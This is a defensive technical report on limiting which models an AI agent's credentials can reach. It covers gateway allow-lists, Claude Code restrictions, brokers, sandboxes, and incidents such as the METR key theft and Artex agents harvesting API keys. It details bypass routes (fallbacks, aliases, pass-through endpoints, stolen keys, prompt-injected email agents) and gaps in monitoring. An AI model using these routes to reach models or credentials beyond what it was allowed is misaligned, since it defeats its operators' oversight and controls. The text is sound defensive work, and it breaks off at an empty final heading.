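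A company can permit a strong model but cap its effort. In Claude Code, a user who asks for more effort than the cap allows still gets an answer, at the capped level. Anthropic offers limits by role, as well as a setting that works with any plan or provider but is enforced only by Claude Code. The agent still has the stronger model under a cap. The cap probably lowers the agent's maximum capability, but the company would have to measure by how much.

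Anthropic keeps Haiku switched on in Claude Enterprise, so an administrator's mistake in restricting models may lower the quality of people's results but doesn't stop their work. A company can do the same at its own gateway by including one dependable model on each program's list of allowed models and having the program fall back to it when a call to another model is refused.

### When the email agent sometimes needs the large model

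Suppose "small" sorts ordinary emails well but often mislabels long complaints, and "large" labels them correctly. Giving the agent access to "large" would mean adding it to both the agent's key and the support team's list, because the gateway requires both lists to permit a model and the team's list contains only "small" and "medium". Changing the team's list would also let any other key in the team with a blank list call "large". And once the agent had access, an attacker who hijacked it could use "large" for anything.

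A separate key for the difficult stage avoids both problems. The company sets up a small service outside the support team that accepts the text of one email and returns one of three words: "billing", "fault" or "refund". The service has no tools, and the email agent cannot read the service's key.

| Key | Who holds it | Models | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The email agent | small | Ordinary daily budget |
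| Long complaints | The separate service | large | 200 calls a day; very short answers |
| Trial | A developer | The newest candidate model | Expires after seven days; test emails only |

When an email arrives, ordinary code counts its words. If there are fewer than 800, the agent sorts the email with "small". Otherwise the code sends it to the service. The language model doesn't make that decision, so an instruction hidden in the email can't directly trigger a call to "large". An attacker could make the email long enough to reach the service, but a successful attack there would only put the message in the wrong queue. If someone hijacks the email agent itself, the agent can send any text to the service, up to the daily limit, and get back one of three words each time.

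If the service is down or has used up its 200 calls, the agent falls back to "small" and marks the email for a person to check. When a better model comes out, the developer tests it with the trial key, and the platform team then changes one list entry.

This arrangement gives the company a second service to maintain, which is reasonable for a job that never changes. It would be much harder for a general coding assistant, because nobody can say in advance which of its tasks will be difficult. For that kind of agent, developers will probably not accept a list shorter than two or three well-tested models with a spending limit.

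## Whether the check covers every way of naming a model

A company's list of allowed models works only if something compares it with the model that actually runs. This looks simple for the email agent, because ordinary code fills in one "model" field and the gateway reads it. A coding assistant can also take a model's name from a command, a settings file or a file in the project it is working on. A server may also switch to a different model after checking the name. If the check misses any of these, the agent can run on a model that isn't on its list.

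### Where Claude Code gets a model's name

Anthropic documents where users of Claude Code can name a model and what happens in each place if the allow-list excludes that model. These places include skills, which are stored sets of instructions for particular kinds of task, and fast mode, which gives quicker responses at a higher price.

| Where the name comes from | Outcome if the list excludes it | Details |
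|---|---|---|
| The `/model` command during a session | Error | The session keeps its current model |
| Launch command, environment variable or saved setting | Substitution | The session starts on the default model, with a warning that names both models |
| The model saved with a resumed session | Substitution | Claude Code chooses a model much as it would for a new session |
| An alias such as "opus" | Substitution | On Anthropic's own API, Claude Code uses the newest permitted version and shows a notice |
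| Subagent | Substitution | It runs on a fallback model, and interactive users get a warning |
| Teammate | Substitution | It runs on a fallback model, with no report |
| Skill | Silent drop | Claude Code ignores the skill's choice and uses the session's model |
| Adviser named in the settings | Drop | The session runs without an adviser |
| Adviser named in the launch command | Error | Claude Code exits, though a background session starts without the adviser |
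| Chain of backup models | Silent drop | Claude Code removes the entry when it reads the chain |
| Fast mode | Error | Claude Code won't turn it on if that would mean switching to an excluded model |
| The Default option | No check | The default model runs unless an administrator has turned on a second setting |

The list also applies to the model a user picks for a background agent. Users can set a variable that changes which model an alias stands for, but they can't use it to point a permitted alias at an excluded model.

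Few of these outcomes are errors, so developers can keep working, but a security team that counted errors would miss most attempts to use an excluded model. If a hijacked session kept requesting Opus subagents, the only sign might be warnings on a screen that nobody was watching.

The Default option is the main gap, because other blocked choices fall back to it. With the earlier list of "sonnet" and "haiku", a developer who starts Claude Code with a command requesting Fable 5.1 usually gets Opus 5.5, which isn't on the list either.

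When the second setting, `enforceAvailableModels`, is on, Default means the first model on the list that the account can use, so the developer in the example would get Sonnet. If the account can't use any model on the list, Claude Code skips the enforcement and shows a warning only in debug mode. Anthropic advises keeping at least one entry that is sure to be available.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, Claude Code checks at startup whether the account can use the default model and looks for another if it can't. It skips excluded models in that search only if the administrator has turned on the same setting.

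### Names stored in files

A user may not have chosen the model that a request names. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent's definition can name its model. Claude Code loads these definitions from five places: the organisation's central settings, the launch command, the project's folder, the user's own folder and installed plugins. Anthropic suggests storing a project's subagents with its code so that a team can share them. A developer who downloads the project then also gets the models a colleague chose for its subagents.

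The agent can write these files too, and a running session usually picks up a change within seconds. Claude Code's list still applies, no matter who wrote the file. A company that reviewed the files only when somebody added them would have no protection against later edits.

Some built-in subagents also have their own models. The one that sets up the status line uses Sonnet, and the one that answers questions about Claude Code uses Haiku. Explore, which searches code, normally uses the main conversation's model, but for many users it uses Opus when that model is Fable. A session that appears to use one model may therefore call several.

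Other tools may restrict models less strictly. In *Subagent Model Out of Allow List*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that a subagent ran on a model outside their selected list. A reply explains that strict lists are a feature of the Enterprise plan. It suggests a rule telling the main model which model to give its subagents, but warns that this won't work for every subagent. A hijacked agent could also ignore such a rule, since it is only an instruction.

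### Checking the model that will run

The safest rule is to check the model that will actually run, after every translation. To put it more exactly, let reach(name) be the set of all the models that could answer a request for that name, counting aliases, routing rules and fallbacks. A key should be able to use the name only if:

**reach(name) ⊆ effective list**

The symbol ⊆ means that every model in the first set is also in the second.

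Suppose the email agent's key lists only "small", but the gateway sends requests to "large" whenever "small" is down. Then reach("small") contains both models but the effective list contains only "small", so the arrangement breaks the rule. In the earlier illustration based on ExploitGym, an outage would raise the number of flaws a hijacked agent could exploit from 7 to 120. The company can turn off the fallback for this key, or add "large" to the list and accept the risk.

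Hivenet warns customers that a request can bypass a key's model restrictions when Hivenet's router falls back to an outside provider. The router's audit logs record the model the caller requested, which makes a switch to another model harder to notice afterwards. Hivenet recommends reviewing fallback rules and model lists together.

Mapping model names to cloud platforms' own identifiers, which an administrator can do in Claude Code's settings, can also let a request bypass the restriction. Anthropic says that Claude Code checks the list against Anthropic's name for the model, not the identifier it sends to the platform. If an administrator mapped a Haiku model to an identifier that runs Opus, a list that permitted only Haiku would let the request through. When an organization has deployed a central list, Claude Code ignores developers' own mappings for models they name directly, so such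 a mistake would have to come from an administrator.

Routers that choose among several copies of a model raise the same problem. Hivenet's restrictions can't distinguish two deployments registered under one name. LiteLLM also lets several deployments share a name, and its router picks one for each request. Adding a stronger model under the name "small" could therefore let credentials limited to "small" reach it, much as pointing the name at that model would. This makes permission to register a deployment nearly as sensitive as permission to edit the lists.

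Fallback between accounts can undo a different restriction, the one on which models an account may use. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway configuration* describes a gateway that companies run themselves and that can try several providers or accounts in order. If one returns a 403 error, which usually means that the account may not use the model, the gateway treats the error much like an outage and tries the next account that offers the model.

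The developer still gets a model that the gateway's own list permits. But if the company blocked that model in the support team's AWS account and permitted it in the research team's, a request from the support team could fail in the first account and succeed in the second. To prevent this, the company can restrict each account to certain groups of users, or give the model a custom name that only one account serves.

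### Requests that take another route

A check that reads only the "model" field works only if every request has one. Anthropic's gateway rejects a request whose model name is missing or isn't text. A gateway that forwarded such a request would leave the choice of model to the provider.

Sometimes the model's name is outside the request body. Amazon Bedrock can take it as part of the web address. Batch jobs, which bundle many requests to run later, commonly name a model for each request inside an uploaded file. A gateway that accepts batch jobs has to either read the whole file or refuse batch jobs from restricted keys.

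Pass-through addresses need particular care. LiteLLM's *Why Pass-Through Endpoints?* explains that the gateway forwards requests from these addresses to the provider's own interface without translating them. This lets a company move an existing program behind the gateway or use a function that only one provider offers. An administrator creates such a route by linking a prefix to a provider's address. In LiteLLM's example, the prefix `/bria` covers every address beneath it, so one entry opens the provider's whole interface, including any functions added later.

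LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* lists using LiteLLM keys on pass-through addresses as a paid feature. A key's model list therefore might not restrict these addresses, even if it restricts the ordinary ones. If the email agent doesn't need pass-through addresses, the simplest solution is to block its key from using them.

Cloud platforms can also have several endpoints. Bedrock's API keys work on two, and AWS controls each with a separate permission, so an administrator who wants to stop all use of these keys has to deny both permissions. The provider's enforcement can also fail. Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* quotes an AWS statement that between 4 December 2025 and 26 January 2026 AWS did not fully enforce some organisation policies for one type of key on one endpoint, a problem it has since fixed.

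When a control can't cover a route, the software can be designed not to start. For example, Anthropic's gateway can't apply Amazon's content filters to requests for one of the two Bedrock endpoints, so it won't start if an administrator turns on the filters and also adds that endpoint. This is inconvenient, but the administrator finds out about the gap immediately.

### On the user's machine or on the server

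Claude Code checks its list of allowed models on the developer's machine. When the list comes from Anthropic's admin console, Anthropic calls it "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device the company doesn't manage, a user can bypass it without administrator rights. A hijacked coding agent that can run commands as that user can do the same, so the list isn't a reliable way to contain it. A list in a settings file on a managed device is stronger, because the operating system can stop the user from editing the file.

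The settings also have to reach the session. Whether they do depends on how the company delivers them:

| Type of session | Settings from the admin console | Settings file on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal or code editor, with an eligible company login | Reach it | Reach it |
| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Reach it, except in a product called Claude Tag | Don't reach it |
| Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app, on the user's machine | Don't reach it | Reach it if the company has deployed the file |
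| Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | Don't reach it | Reach it |
| Automated job with a key from the Claude Console | Don't reach it | Reach it |

The last row is easy to overlook. In Anthropic's systems, a Console key belongs to a different organisation from the company's Team or Enterprise account, even if the same people run both. An automated job that uses a Console key therefore never receives the company's list from the admin console, and nobody watches this kind of session.

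Another gap can occur on a machine's first launch, when a session may open shortly before the settings arrive. If the download fails and the machine has no saved copy, Claude Code normally continues without them. An administrator can make it exit instead, but then an outage at Anthropic's settings server would stop developers from starting work.

A check on the server doesn't depend on the caller's software. Anthropic's gateway sends its list to Claude Code and also compares it with every request for a model. It returns a 400 error for an excluded model, even if somebody has modified Claude Code on the developer's machine. The two checks differ in some details:

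- **Empty list.** The gateway blocks every model. Claude Code alone still allows the Default option.
- **Excluded default.** The gateway refuses requests until the developer picks a permitted model. On the gateway, `enforceAvailableModels` mainly spares developers these errors, whereas in Claude Code alone it closes a security gap.
- **Blocked versions.** The gateway itself checks blocks on particular models only from version 2.1.299. With an older gateway, that restriction depends on the developer's machine.

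Someone who signs in to the gateway but matches none of the administrator's policies can use every model in the catalogue by default, so Anthropic suggests adding a final policy that matches everyone. If an administrator moves a developer to a more restricted group, the change takes effect when the developer's session token is renewed, within an hour by default. The developer's machine, rather than the gateway, enforces some rules, including those that forbid particular tools or commands.

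A server-side check can also exempt some credentials. Anthropic's servers enforce Claude Enterprise's model restrictions when a session starts, but organisation service keys are exempt. An unattended agent with such a key could therefore call a model that no employee may use.

### Testing that refusals happen

To find out whether the restriction works, an operator has to send a request that should fail, because a settings page shows only what an administrator intended.

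LiteLLM recommends testing a key's model restriction with two requests. In its example, the key may call only gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol. The operator calls gpt-6.1-sol, which should succeed, and then claude-sonnet-5, which should be refused. If the operator sent only the second request, an expired key or a provider outage could be mistaken for a working restriction.

Hivenet adds two checks on what a restricted key can find out. The list of models should show only the permitted ones, and a request for details of a forbidden model should return 404, as if the model did not exist. A misspelled name would also return 404, so the operator should first check the name against the administrator's catalogue, which shows every registered model.

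For the email agent, a fuller set of tests would look like this:

| Request with the agent's key | Expected result | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "small" | An answer | A broken key or an incorrect list |
| "medium" | Refusal | A blank list on the key, since the team permits this model |
| "frontier" | Refusal | No working list on either the key or the team |
| Every other name for "frontier" | Refusal | A check that recognises only one spelling |
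| No model name | Refusal | A default model that the list doesn't cover |
| "frontier" through batch jobs and pass-through addresses | Refusal | A route with no check |
| "small", while a test copy of the gateway has that model switched off | An error, or an answer from a permitted model | A fallback outside the list |

For the last test, the operator should look at the provider's usage records to see which model answered, because the gateway's log may contain only the name in the request.

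An operator can also look for risky fallbacks before testing them. LiteLLM's model list can include each model's fallbacks, but it shows only one type per request. The operator therefore needs three requests to see the general fallbacks, those for long inputs, and those for content that a model rejects. In LiteLLM's sample response, gpt-6.1-sol can fall back to claude-sonnet-5, which the key in the paired test should not be able to call. An operator with both that fallback and that key on one gateway would need to test whether the key's list of allowed models also restricts the fallback.

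The error code alone may not explain a refusal. Hivenet returns a 403 if a model is missing from an ordinary allow-list. But if an administrator restricts a key by setting a quota for each permitted model, a request for any other model gets a 429, the usual code for too many requests. The audit log records both kinds of 429 under the same label. A tester should read the error message as well as the code, and check that the key hasn't used up its quota.

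In Claude Code, the command `claude doctor` reports whether the settings from the admin console loaded, failed to load, don't exist or were skipped. Even if the settings loaded, the list may not work, so the operator should also start a session with a blocked model and check which model runs. In automated sessions, the `modelUsage` field in the result names the model Claude Code used. This test would catch cases where a developer asks for Fable and gets Opus.

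Tests need to be repeated because restrictions can change unintentionally. If an edited list of keys contains a mistake, Hivenet's router keeps using the old list. When the router restarts, it loses any keys an administrator added while it was running, and somebody has to enter them again with the right restrictions. Sonrai Security also concluded from AWS's lapse that organisations should test their own access controls rigorously.

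A company could run the forbidden requests automatically every day and after each change to the gateway. These requests can also test the monitoring. On Hivenet's router, a request that an ordinary allow-list refuses should appear in the audit log as `model_forbidden`. If a test request is refused but the security team gets no alert, the team probably wouldn't hear about a real attempt either.

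## Whether an agent can go round the gateway

A gateway can refuse only the calls that reach it, and it applies the permissions of whichever key the caller sends. A compromised agent whose own key doesn't allow "frontier" might find a colleague's virtual key that allows more models, or the company's provider key, which works at the provider's own address. It might instead use an outside account or a model that anyone can download. An intruder could also take over the gateway.

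The risk of an agent bypassing the gateway is greatest when the agent can run commands, because it can then contact any address its network allows, using any key it can read.

Leaked keys are common. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the security company GitGuardian of nearly 24 million keys, passwords and other secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024. Some would no longer have worked, but the paper also cites older research which found that many leaked secrets stayed valid long after publication.

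### Agents that hold no key

Kenney and colleagues argue that an agent should never hold a reusable key. If a user pastes a key into a chat or a developer puts one in a prompt, copies can spread to the conversation history, the logs, the agent's memory and the code it writes. A hidden instruction or a mistake can then expose any of them.

The alternative is a broker, a separate process that holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests:

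1. The agent names a service, or puts a meaningless placeholder where the key would go.
2. The broker checks that the agent may contact that service.
3. The broker attaches the real key and forwards the request.
4. The service's answer goes back to the agent without the key.

The agent also runs in a sandbox that blocks outbound traffic by default, so it can connect only to approved destinations. Otherwise, it could use a key it found elsewhere to call a provider directly.

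A broker limits what a hijacker can steal, but the agent can still use the key without seeing it. If the broker attaches the provider key to any request to the provider, the agent can bypass the gateway and request the model "frontier". It is safer for the broker to attach the agent's virtual key and approve only the gateway's address, so that the gateway checks every model call against its list of allowed models.

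### A test of one broker

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the sandbox where Corvic's agents run their code. The code was given a connection to GitHub in one experiment and to FRED, a service that publishes economic data, in the other. Each time, it received only the connection's name.

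They wrote down the result they expected from each probe before running it. Some probes had to fail, but others had to succeed, because a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing. The code sent GitHub a request, without a key, to identify the account it was using. GitHub identified the account, so the broker had attached the key. In both experiments, the code found no key in the sandbox's environment variables. In the FRED experiment, it also found none in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials. The code sent requests to websites that return whatever they receive, and no key came back. OpenAI's API, which neither connection covered, returned an error saying the request had no key. Attempts to get credentials from the underlying cloud platform timed out.

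All 16 security probes gave the expected result, but the connection to FRED failed because whoever set it up had configured the broker to send the key in a header, and FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but an agent that needed the data could not have retrieved it.

Sixteen probes of one product, run by its maker, are enough to show that the design can work, but not to measure how often it fails. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, what happens if an intruder controls an approved destination, or whether the audit logs were complete. They also didn't try to hijack an agent that was using the broker, which they consider the most useful next experiment.

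They also used their own judgment to score eight threats with and without the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The threat from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the threat from hidden instructions fell from 25 to 12. The threat from a connection with too many permissions, which a model list can reduce, fell only from 20 to 15 because the broker doesn't change what a key allows.

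### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, uses the same basic design. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that the agent sees only a placeholder for each key. When it sends a request containing one, a proxy makes two separate checks:

- The network policy must allow this program to contact this destination.
- The key's own settings must include the destination's host, port and path.

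If both checks pass, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. If only the network check passes, it returns a 403 error. A GitHub token therefore can't go to another website, even one that the agent is allowed to contact for other reasons. The proxy also refuses a request whose placeholder has expired or doesn't match any key.

OpenShell's network rules apply to individual programs, according to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026). If an administrator opens an address for one tool, the agent can't reach it with another. OpenShell also limits which files the agent can read, which makes other people's keys harder to find.

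Calls to models can go through `inference.local`, an address inside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes how a router then discards any key the caller sent, replaces the model name with the one an administrator chose, and adds the provider key. NVIDIA's sample code requests a model called "anything" and still gets the configured model. This is in effect an allow-list with one entry, and a key stolen from a colleague has no effect on these calls.

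The drawback is that all the sandboxes under one OpenShell gateway share a single provider and model on this route, so a planner and an executor that need different models couldn't both use it. An administrator can let agents contact a provider directly instead, but OpenShell then applies only its network rules and no longer overwrites the model name. A company that needs several models could approve the address of its own gateway and tie each agent's virtual key to that address. The agent would then choose a model, and the company's gateway would check it against the list.

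Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy for Docker's sandboxes, with exceptions that administrators should look for. A packaged agent can include a setting that sends a real sign-in token into the sandbox. Signing in from inside some third-party agents also leaves the real token in the sandbox, where a hijacker could copy it.

### Keys from other organisations

Many companies let staff and programs contact Anthropic directly. A rule that approves Anthropic's address can't distinguish the company's own keys from a contractor's key in a shared folder or an employee's personal key.

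Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how a company can block credentials from organisations it hasn't approved. The company's network proxy adds a header listing the approved organisations to every request to Anthropic. Anthropic returns a 403 error if the credential belongs to an organisation that isn't on the list. The check covers API keys, sign-in tokens and ordinary logins to the website and app. To add the header, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which not every company does. The proxy should also overwrite any such header already in the request, so that an agent can't supply its own.

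Tenant restrictions apply to organisations, not models. A colleague's key and the company's own provider key both pass the check. The restrictions don't cover other providers and can't stop someone from using a stolen key outside the company's network.

They can have a side effect on a company with both Claude Enterprise and Claude Console accounts, because Anthropic treats these as separate organisations. If the proxy approves only the Enterprise organisation, Anthropic will reject the company's Console keys. That would stop unattended jobs from using Console keys to avoid the Enterprise model restrictions. It would also break a gateway whose provider key came from the Console, unless the proxy treated the gateway's traffic differently.

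The table compares the controls for an agent whose sandbox can reach the company's gateway but no model provider:

| Route to a stronger model | List on the agent's key | Broker | Closed outbound traffic | Tenant restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own key, sent to the gateway | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A colleague's virtual key, sent to the gateway | No effect | Blocks it if the broker overwrites the caller's key | No effect | No effect |
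| The company's provider key, sent to the provider | No effect | Keeps the key away from the agent | Blocks it | No effect |
| Another organisation's Anthropic key, sent to Anthropic | No effect | No effect on a key found elsewhere | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| An outside company's hosted model | No effect | No effect | Blocks it | No effect |

Closing outbound traffic blocks the most routes, but not the simplest, which is to request "frontier" through the gateway with the agent's own key. The agent needs the gateway to do its job, so only the model list blocks that request.

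### How much the list adds when other models are available

These controls restrict the agent, but a person who has hijacked it may have models of their own. Such a person could ask an outside model what to do next and pass the instructions to the agent. The list then lowers the agent's capability ceiling without lowering the attacker's by as much. Its added value is the set of tasks left after two subtractions:

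**added value = tasks the blocked model can do − tasks the permitted models can do − tasks a model available elsewhere can do**

If the attacker can buy the blocked model from its provider, blocking it only saves the company the bill. But providers refuse or ban some customers, and the best alternative for those attackers may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In cybersecurity, which matters more here, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months.

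Estimates also vary with the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks may be the better guide.

A gap in months can be roughly converted into a gap in ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports estimates by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. For closed models, this length was 8 to 12 hours of an expert's work and doubled every 5.5 months. Taking 10 hours as the midpoint, a model that lags by *m* months would manage:

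**task length = 10 ÷ 2^(m ÷ 5.5) hours**

If open models lag by three months, they can do tasks that take an expert about 6.9 hours. If they lag by seven months, that falls to about 4.1 hours. On these figures, blocking the best closed model denies the attacker only tasks longer than that, up to ten hours. This is a rough guide, because Mozilla's doubling time doesn't come from hacking tasks specifically. Open models can already do serious hacking work. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open model, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the fixes.

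A hijacked agent on an ordinary office server couldn't run a large open model. The files for Kimi K3, an earlier version of Raschka's leading open model, take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware, the model needs at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, and Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more processors. Smaller models are easier to run but much weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

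But an attacker with an account and an internet connection can rent a model instead of running one on their own hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through its developer's API, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). NVIDIA notes that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, also offers cloud-hosted models under names such as `qwen3.5:cloud`. An administrator who approves Ollama for running small models should check that it can't reach the large hosted ones.

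The list's benefit therefore depends on who controls the agent and what they can reach:

| Situation | Best model available elsewhere | What blocking "frontier" adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email; the sender gets no reply and outbound traffic is closed | None during the attack | The whole gap between "small" and "frontier" |
| An agent misbehaves on its own; outbound traffic is closed | A small model that fits on its machine, if it can get one | Most of that gap |
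| An agent misbehaves on its own; outbound traffic is open | A hosted model, if it can get an account | The gap between "frontier" and the hosted model |
| A person steers the agent step by step | Any model that person can buy, rent or run | The blocked model's lead, or nothing if they can buy it too |

The email agent mostly faces the attack in the first row. A sender can use the best model available to plan the hidden text, but can't ask that model about what the agent finds unless the agent has a way to send information back. The list of allowed models helps most in that situation. It helps least against a skilled intruder with an account at a model provider, unless the company's gateway offers a model that the public can't buy, such as the vetted Mythos 5.1.

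### The gateway as a target

Moving keys from agents into a gateway gives an intruder one place to find them all. Three cases from 2026 involved LiteLLM, and intruders have also run a campaign to harvest keys from exposed gateways.

On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, and sent them to an outside address. Programs often keep provider keys in environment variables. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code could spread to clusters of servers. LiteLLM believes the attack began with a compromised security scanner in its build process.

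LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), a cyber alert for England's health service, gives times almost three hours apart. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image or its cloud service were not affected. But some companies that had never set up a LiteLLM gateway were at risk, because other agent software installs LiteLLM as a component. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

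In August Microsoft described an attack on a running LiteLLM gateway. The intruders probably got in through flaws in its exposed web interface. They read the provider keys, the master key and the database password from the gateway's environment variables, then used the password to copy records of models and virtual keys from the database. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and gave themselves a way to return. Microsoft does not say what anyone later did with the stolen keys.

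Microsoft found a different method in an attack on RAGFlow, a system that answers questions from a company's documents. The intruders changed the program so that it sent them each new provider key when an administrator entered it. Replacing a stolen key would have given them the new one until somebody removed the altered code.

The third case came from the security company Darktrace. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that an intruder used a cloud server named "LiteLLM-Proxy" to mine cryptocurrency in June. The server had permission to call models on Amazon Bedrock, so whoever controlled it could probably have called them. Darktrace couldn't prove how the intruder got in and found no link to known flaws in LiteLLM. The day after the mining, a different account in the same customer's systems tried to list and call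 Bedrock models and failed, but Darktrace found no evidence connecting the two events.

A model list doesn't stop an intruder who has a provider key, because the key works without the gateway. An intruder with the gateway's master key or write access to its database can change the lists, and one who controls its software can remove the model check.

In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) describe a system that controls what agents may do in other applications. They state that they treat the agent as untrusted but have to trust the software that enforces the permissions and the people who set them.

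Microsoft advises companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", which means protecting them like a company's most sensitive systems. It recommends keeping provider keys in a dedicated secret store instead of environment variables, and keeping the gateway's management pages off the public internet. It also recommends blocking the gateway's own outbound traffic except to the model providers and other services it needs. Blocking this traffic wouldn't stop an intruder from reading the keys, but it would make them harder to send out.

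A company can also limit which models a stolen provider key can call, by setting a second model list where someone who breaks into the gateway can't change it. OpenAI's project lists and AWS's access policies both allow this. Such a list is less useful with an ordinary gateway, because the gateway's provider key has to cover every model the company offers. The company in the example could solve this by running a separate gateway for its researchers, with its own provider key for "frontier", and limiting the main gateway's key to the other three models. An intruder who took over the main gateway could then give the email agent access to "large" but not "frontier".

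## What intruders and agents reached with real credentials

In March 2026 an intruder stole a key from the evaluation group METR, whose practice of keeping its most sensitive keys separate limited the damage. Developers sometimes let METR test models before release or with safeguards switched off, so some of its keys work for models that nobody can buy. METR (2026) describes four categories of data, two of which have their own credentials:

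| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that anyone can read | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models, or outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys for unreleased models, for hidden reasoning, or for models without their normal safeguards |
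| Highly sensitive information | Details of a developer's architectures, training, release dates or internal incidents | None listed |

Models that a government has restricted also belong in the "sensitive" category. METR keeps the last two categories behind internal barriers and makes the first two easy for its researchers to use.

### The METR theft

A METR researcher with no access to the sensitive categories was running agents on a personal cloud server, deliberately placed on the public internet behind a Google login. But the app was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI had written most of it, and a flaw silently disabled the login check. For several days, anyone who found the server could use it.

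METR suspects the intruder searched lists of newly registered websites for words associated with AI agents. The intruder then asked one of the agents for its key and got it. They also installed a login key of their own so they could return to the server.

The stolen key belonged to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free.

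METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice the theft sooner. Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many odd errors, so heavy traffic didn't look suspicious. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding rate limits. METR also wasn't paying for the usage, so no budget ran out, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. The theft ended after METR realised that the extra usage wasn't part of an evaluation. It traced the usage to the server, revoked all the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the machine.

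Using separate keys protected the most sensitive models. METR found no sign that the thief reached anything beyond the one key, and its security consultant, Calif, confirmed the findings. If the server had held a key for all of METR's models, the thief could have spent those three weeks using unreleased models or models without safeguards.

The separation did much less to limit the use of public models. METR mentions no narrower limit on which public models the key could call, so the thief may have been able to use the most capable ones on sale. The separation also didn't reduce the bill or help METR notice the theft.

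METR says that the stolen key belonged to the public-models account and that the researcher had no sensitive access. It does not say that a gateway's allow-list kept the thief away from the sensitive models. A month earlier, METR had described a similar control, an internal proxy that authorises each request and lets only researchers working on an unreleased model's evaluation generate output from that model. But the thief had a provider key, which would normally work without going through METR's proxy.

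Separation can also fail by mistake. In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database that was supposed to hold results only from non-sensitive models, but somebody had also put some sensitive data in it. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, and METR had received a tip that they might be looking for access to frontier models. They tried the exposed address in passing but apparently never found the bug that would have let them read unpublished data. An independent researcher found it and told METR.

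### Artex

From October to November 2026, Amazon recorded a campaign in which agents stole keys on their operators' instructions. The agents ran on Artex, an open-source program for testing an organisation's defences. A planning agent in Artex splits the operator's goal into tasks, and worker agents run hacking tools and interpret the results, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

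The agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted any keys and checked that they worked. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the operators had told the agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Working keys went into a shared pool, which the agents used for the model calls they needed to find more keys. Gateways were priority targets because one gateway can hold keys for several providers.

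Amazon learned this partly from decoy servers it had set up to look like popular services for reaching AI models. When the agents tried to use these servers, the requests they sent contained their own records of what they had been doing.

The records captured by Amazon's decoys list hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not confirm every result in them, and the agents may not have broken into every target. The published accounts don't specify which models the stolen keys could call or how long each key worked. The length of the campaign is also unclear. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives 3 October to 5 November as the period when the decoys captured the records. Cybernews gives the same dates for the start of the campaign and its disruption by Amazon, while Columbus Post puts the end in mid-November.

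The original developer made Artex's code unavailable on 8 October, but copies continued to spread. Amazon notified customers who might have been affected, and each customer then had to replace its own keys.

Given this grading, a short model list might help, because a key that can call only a small model would presumably get a low grade, and a thief might then ignore it or use it less. But it could still help pay for routine work as part of a pool, and no published account describes what the operators did with low-graded keys.

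Some of the credentials stolen in attacks with Artex were unrelated to AI models. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, investigated a case in which attackers got a token for a whole account, with no restriction on network addresses or request rates. Cloudflare saw about 400 requests for copies of databases within an hour, but did not confirm whether any succeeded. A list of allowed models would not have affected those requests.

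### OpenCode

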